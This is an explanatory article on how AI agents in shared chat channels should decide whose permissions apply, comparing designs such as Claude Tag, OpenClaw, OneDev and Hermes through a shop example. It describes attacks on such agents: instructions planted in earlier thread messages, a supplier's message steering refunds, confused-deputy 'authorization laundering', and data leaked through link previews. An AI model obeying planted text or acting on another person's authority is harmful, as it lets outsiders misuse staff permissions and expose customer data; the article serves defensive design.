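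Keycard's example agent reads up to 200 earlier messages in the thread when it receives a request. Girouard accepts that someone could plant an instruction there that later runs with another person's permissions. She answers that the instruction could then reach only what that person can reach, much less than a shared account could. This is a good argument for limiting damage, but it doesn't show that Ben wanted the refunds.

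A stricter rule would allow only what everyone whose words the model has read may order. If *W* is the set of those people, the agent may do

$$P_{\text{strict}} = \bigcap_{w \in W} P(w)$$

One message from the supplier would then block every action. Even without the supplier, Cleo's list would block Ben's refunds, although she had only looked up the orders for him. The rule is safe but prevents colleagues from helping one another.

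Most products check only who starts a run. Siddiqui asked on the support site of OneDev, a code-hosting platform, whether comments from people with no authority over a public project would influence its agents (*Question about AI user responsiveness towards users who are not authoritative*). OneDev's service desk replied that administrators choose who can mention an agent to start it, and that the agent refuses anyone else. But once the agent starts, it loads the whole discussion, including comments from people it would have refused.

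Siddiqui later reported that an agent sometimes chose whom to mention by copying examples from old comments, even after he had changed its system prompt. This is one user's report, but it shows that comments can influence an agent without anyone attacking it. The service desk said the behavior was expected and suggested listing the permitted names in the system prompt and telling the agent that the list overrides the history. That may help, but it still relies on the model to follow the rule.

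Some harnesses instead filter the messages that reach the model. Duragent's *Group Chat* describes separate settings for whether the model sees a sender's messages and whether those messages trigger a reply. The shop could let Cleo's messages provide context without triggering a reply, and hide the supplier's messages altogether. OpenClaw can also remove quoted text and earlier messages written by people who are not on the allowlist, but keeps them by default.

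Like the gate that Yang and colleagues tested, filtering can remove context the agent needs. OpenClaw therefore has a setting that hides such messages unless an allowed person explicitly quotes them. Filtering also can't separate Ben's wishes from Cleo's when both people are allowed. For the eight refunds, the agent should show Ben the orders and amounts and wait for him to confirm them. His confirmation would authorise those refunds, whoever first suggested them.

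### An identity for each channel

Claude Tag, which Anthropic released for Slack in June 2026, attaches permissions to the channel. According to Anthropic's documentation, what Claude can do in a channel "never changes based on who asked". Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) explains that the agent has its own account in each connected service, and that administrators decide what it can reach from each channel. Each private channel has a separate identity, while public channels share one.

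Claude works in a sandbox that contains none of these credentials. When it contacts another service, a proxy checks the destination against the administrators' rules and adds the credential to the request. Someone who tricks Claude therefore can't make it reveal a credential, but may still get it to use one. The documented check covers destinations, so a limit on refunds would have to come from the payment company or the credential's own permissions.

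Anthropic gives two reasons for not using the requester's permissions. Agents increasingly work after the requester has logged off, and when several people direct an agent, no single person's permissions are always the right ones. The design works best for a team whose members all have the same permissions. Administrators set it up once and can end the agent's access everywhere by revoking one identity.

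The shop could use it by keeping the supplier in a channel where Claude has no access to orders or refunds. Cleo would have a private channel where Claude can only read orders, and Ana and Ben would share another where it can also pay refunds with a key capped at $200. Ana could tell Claude to pay larger refunds in a direct message, where it uses the account and connections of the person messaging it. This works for all four people only because Ana has divided them into channels that match their permissions.

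Borah (2026) calls the channel design "authorization laundering" in *7 Claude Tag Security Risks*, an article on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. He argues that someone without access to a code repository can have Claude read it because the channel has access, which makes Claude a confused deputy. A product manager could also have Claude undo a software release that they could not undo themselves. Borah works for Akto, which sells security controls for agents, so he has a commercial interest in the criticism.

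In its June post, published before Borah's article, Anthropic had already acknowledged that a member without access to a repository can have Claude read it if the channel allows it. Anthropic calls this unusual but necessary for agents that work independently and serve several people. It says administrators can limit a channel to what its least-privileged member may do and, on Enterprise plans, restrict who can use Claude. It also plans an optional check that would let Claude act only if both the channel and the person asking have permission.

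*Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* (2026) was published by the security company Tenable after it discussed the design with Anthropic. It explains that if an organisation restricts who may use Claude, other people can't start sessions, and Claude treats their messages in existing threads as untrusted. This addresses part of the ten-message problem, though Claude still has to judge how much untrusted text should influence it. Tenable adds that the planned check will be an option alongside the present design, and that an organisation will also be able to rely on the user's identity alone in a particular channel.

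Whether "laundering" is a fair word depends on what the administrator decided. If Ana gives a channel access to refunds knowing that Cleo is a member, she has in effect allowed Cleo to order them. But if she later adds the supplier to discuss deliveries, she may not realise that she has given him the same power. Oasis Security's *Claude Tag* therefore calls a Slack invitation "an access grant". Tenable disagrees, because the invitation gives the new member no permissions of their own. Both descriptions are accurate, but Oasis Security's matters more to Ana, since the supplier can order refunds either way. Anthropic's documentation, which Tenable quotes, warns that for a public channel "the channel’s join policy becomes the effective access control".

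Anthropic also says that, with no personal credentials involved, a shared channel can never give people access to someone's private documents. But Tenable reports that for services such as Google Drive, the channel uses the credential of the administrator who connected the service. If Ana connected Drive with her everyday account, the channel might reach her private files. She should instead connect an account created for the agent.

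Notes can also cross between channels. Anthropic says that what Claude learns in a private channel never appears in the wider workspace. Its documentation also says that Claude can save notes from a public channel and read them in every channel. People outside a private channel could therefore influence its decisions, even though they can't see its information. For example, the supplier's claim about faulty mugs could reach the refund channel as a saved note, even though he has never been a member.

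Anthropic's *Tag Claude in Slack* promises that an organisation can always find out what Claude did and who asked for it. Borah points out that the connected service records only Claude's account, so an investigator has to match its log with Anthropic's. Matching the logs can identify the requester afterwards, but a payment company that sees only Claude's account can't refuse Cleo's requests while accepting Ben's.

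### One set of permissions for the whole agent

OpenClaw's trust model is broader still, since everyone who may message an agent shares that agent's permissions. OpenClaw's controls mostly determine who can reach the agent and when.

| Control | What it decides | What it doesn't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing | Whether a new person may send the agent private messages | The people whom the owner has approved |
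| Group allowlist | Which groups the agent accepts, and who may start it there | Ben from Cleo, once both are on the list |
| Mention gate | Whether a message in a group starts a run | The request from the earlier messages that the model reads with it |

With pairing, a stranger who messages the agent receives a code, and the agent ignores the message unless the owner approves it. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the code expires after an hour. Approval covers only private messages, so OpenClaw uses separate allowlists for groups. A mention gate, which makes the agent respond only when someone names it, saves money and stops the agent from interrupting. It does little to control access, because anyone on the list can type the agent's name.

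OpenClaw's guidance allows a company team to share an agent if its members trust one another and use it only for business. It recommends a separate machine and accounts, with no one's personal accounts signed in. This is sensible for people with equal permissions, but the shop's staff may trust one another and still have different jobs. Ana may trust Cleo not to steal and still not want her to decide on refunds.

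For people who don't trust one another, OpenClaw's solution is to use separate gateways. The shop could run three, each with an agent for one member of staff. Ben's agent would have a key capped at $200 and would accept messages only from Ben. Like Keycard's design, this gives each person their own permissions, but it uses three copies of the agent instead of changing credentials between requests. The setup is easy to understand but tedious to maintain, and each agent might still read other people's messages in the channel.

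Three agents on one gateway would not be isolated from each other by default. Under OpenClaw's current settings, an agent that runs outside a sandbox can read and message the sessions of every other agent on the gateway, so Cleo's agent could pass a refund request to Ana's. An operator can narrow this access, but OpenClaw describes even its named operator roles as aids to collaboration, not isolation between users.

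OpenClaw does make one distinction by sender. According to its *Tool and agent permissions*, only the owner can use the tool that reads the gateway's configuration and installs updates, because the configuration can contain secrets. OSV's *GHSA-2hm8-rqrm-xfjq* (2026) describes a medium-rated flaw that let some approved people who were not owners use more of this tool than OpenClaw intended. The flaw affected only certain private chats, but it shows that even a two-level distinction can fail if the code that checks it has a bug.

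Approvals can also become permissions for the whole agent. When Hermes asks about a dangerous command, the user can choose "always". Nous Research says Hermes saves this choice and applies it to all future sessions. In some cases it also covers scheduled jobs. Ana might intend her approval to cover only her own requests, but Hermes would also run the command for Ben.

### What everyone in the channel may read

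An agent's permission to fetch a record doesn't determine where it may post that record. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) describes a hypothetical case, which it credits to the OpenID Foundation, a developer of standards for online identity. An agent has a finance director's access, and a junior analyst asks it about the pay budget in a shared channel. The agent looks up executive salaries, which the director may see, and posts them where everyone can read them.

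Kolhe works for Okta, which sells identity software. He proposes that the agent should retrieve only what every recipient may see. If *R* is the set of people who can read the reply, and *D*(*m*) is the data that member *m* may read, the agent may post

$$D_{\text{post}} = \bigcap_{m \in R} D(m)$$

For the shop's channel, this gives

$$\{\text{orders}\} \cap \{\text{orders}\} \cap \{\text{orders}\} \cap \varnothing = \varnothing$$

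The three sets of orders belong to Ana, Ben and Cleo, and the empty set belongs to the supplier. The agent can't post the customer's note while the supplier is in the chat. If he leaves, the agent can post it no matter which of the three asks. The agent can also share the note with Cleo in a private message, because she is the only reader.

The formula resembles the default for unlabelled messages, but it applies to the people who will read the answer rather than those who could have written the request. If the shop applied the audience rule to commands, Ben couldn't refund $40 while Cleo was in the channel, because she isn't allowed to pay refunds. If it applied the sender rule to replies, the supplier could read any order that Ben asked about.

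When the sender can read a reply, the agent doesn't need to check separately whether the sender may see the data, because the audience rule already covers everyone who can read it. The agent still needs the separate check on refunds. The supplier would learn something about an order even from a public confirmation that the agent had refunded order 1182, so the safest course is to pay the refund and confirm it to Ben privately.

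Kolhe wants the software to calculate the intersection before the agent retrieves anything, so that the model never receives data it must withhold. Okta says its software can do the calculation in milliseconds, but publishes no test of an agent in a busy channel. The approach also depends on an accurate record of what each member may read.

Kolhe's evidence only loosely supports his proposal. He cites four serious security flaws from 2025 and concludes that none of the systems checked whether all recipients were allowed to see the data. In the ServiceNow case, the attacker impersonated a legitimate user, so a check on that user's permissions would have passed. In the other three, data left through web addresses, not through replies to colleagues. One attack on a Slack connector hid data in a link, which Slack's software opened to make a preview. The channel's member list would include neither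 the preview software nor the attacker's server. These cases support checking every place an agent sends data, which is broader than checking a channel's membership. By default, for example, OpenClaw lets agents with its messaging tool send messages to other conversations and chat services.

The audience also changes. Tenable notes that someone who joins a Slack channel can read its earlier messages. If the shop posts order details while only staff are present and invites the supplier a month later, he can read them, even though the agent checked the audience correctly at the time. Data that the agent retrieved before he joined may also remain in its session. The shop would have to treat future members as readers or start a new channel before inviting guests.

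Girouard's example agent has no complete audience check, and she writes that she has not seen any vendor demonstrate one while people join and leave. She suggests sending the answer privately when any member fails the check. This is less convenient for a team that wants to work in the open, but the agent doesn't have to refuse the person who asked.

### When nobody sent the message

Suppose Ana's Monday job refunds late orders and then posts a summary in the channel. No member has sent a message, so there is no sender whose permissions could apply. Girouard uses the agent's own identity for scheduled work. The shop then has to either decide separately what the agent may do by itself or save a person's account with the job, as some schedulers do.

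Channel permissions still work for scheduled tasks. Anthropic's documentation describes a scheduled task and a message to Claude as two ways of starting the same process, with the same access. This is an advantage of the design, but the permissions show only that the channel may issue refunds, not that anyone still wants them. The planned check on users is harder to apply to a scheduled task. Anthropic says the check will use the permissions of the "requesting user", but it hasn't explained in its announcement who that is when a task starts months after someone set it up.

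Permissions for the whole agent also work without a sender, but allowlists and mention gates check incoming chat messages, so they don't apply to a job started by a timer. The shop would therefore have to check who creates the job. In earlier OpenClaw documentation, only the owner could use the scheduling tool. The newer page explicitly reserves only the configuration tool for the owner, and advises operators to deny both tools to agents that handle untrusted content. Hermes by default blocks dangerous commands in scheduled runs, because nobody is there to approve them.

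The audience rule applies in the same way whether Ben or a schedule started the run, because the channel has the same readers. If the supplier is in the channel on Monday, the agent shouldn't post the summary there, but it could send it to Ana instead. The rule doesn't cover whether the agent should have paid the refunds.

Background workers also complicate permissions, because a program can start an agent in more than one way. OneDev keeps separate permissions for people who mention an agent and for projects that assign work to it. In Siddiqui's setup, a rule assigned an agent to review every proposed code change, while a second agent requested the same reviews by mentioning the first. Both routes were permitted, so the reviews ran twice. Siddiqui fixed this by letting only the parent task start them.

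If a worker posts in the shop's channel through its own account, the message has a stable sender ID, but the ID identifies the worker, not whoever gave it the task. If Ana adds that account to the allowlist so the agent will answer it, anyone who can edit the worker's cards may be able to reach the agent through the worker. The account should have its own narrow permissions, and any refund it requests should come with separate proof of who asked for the refund.
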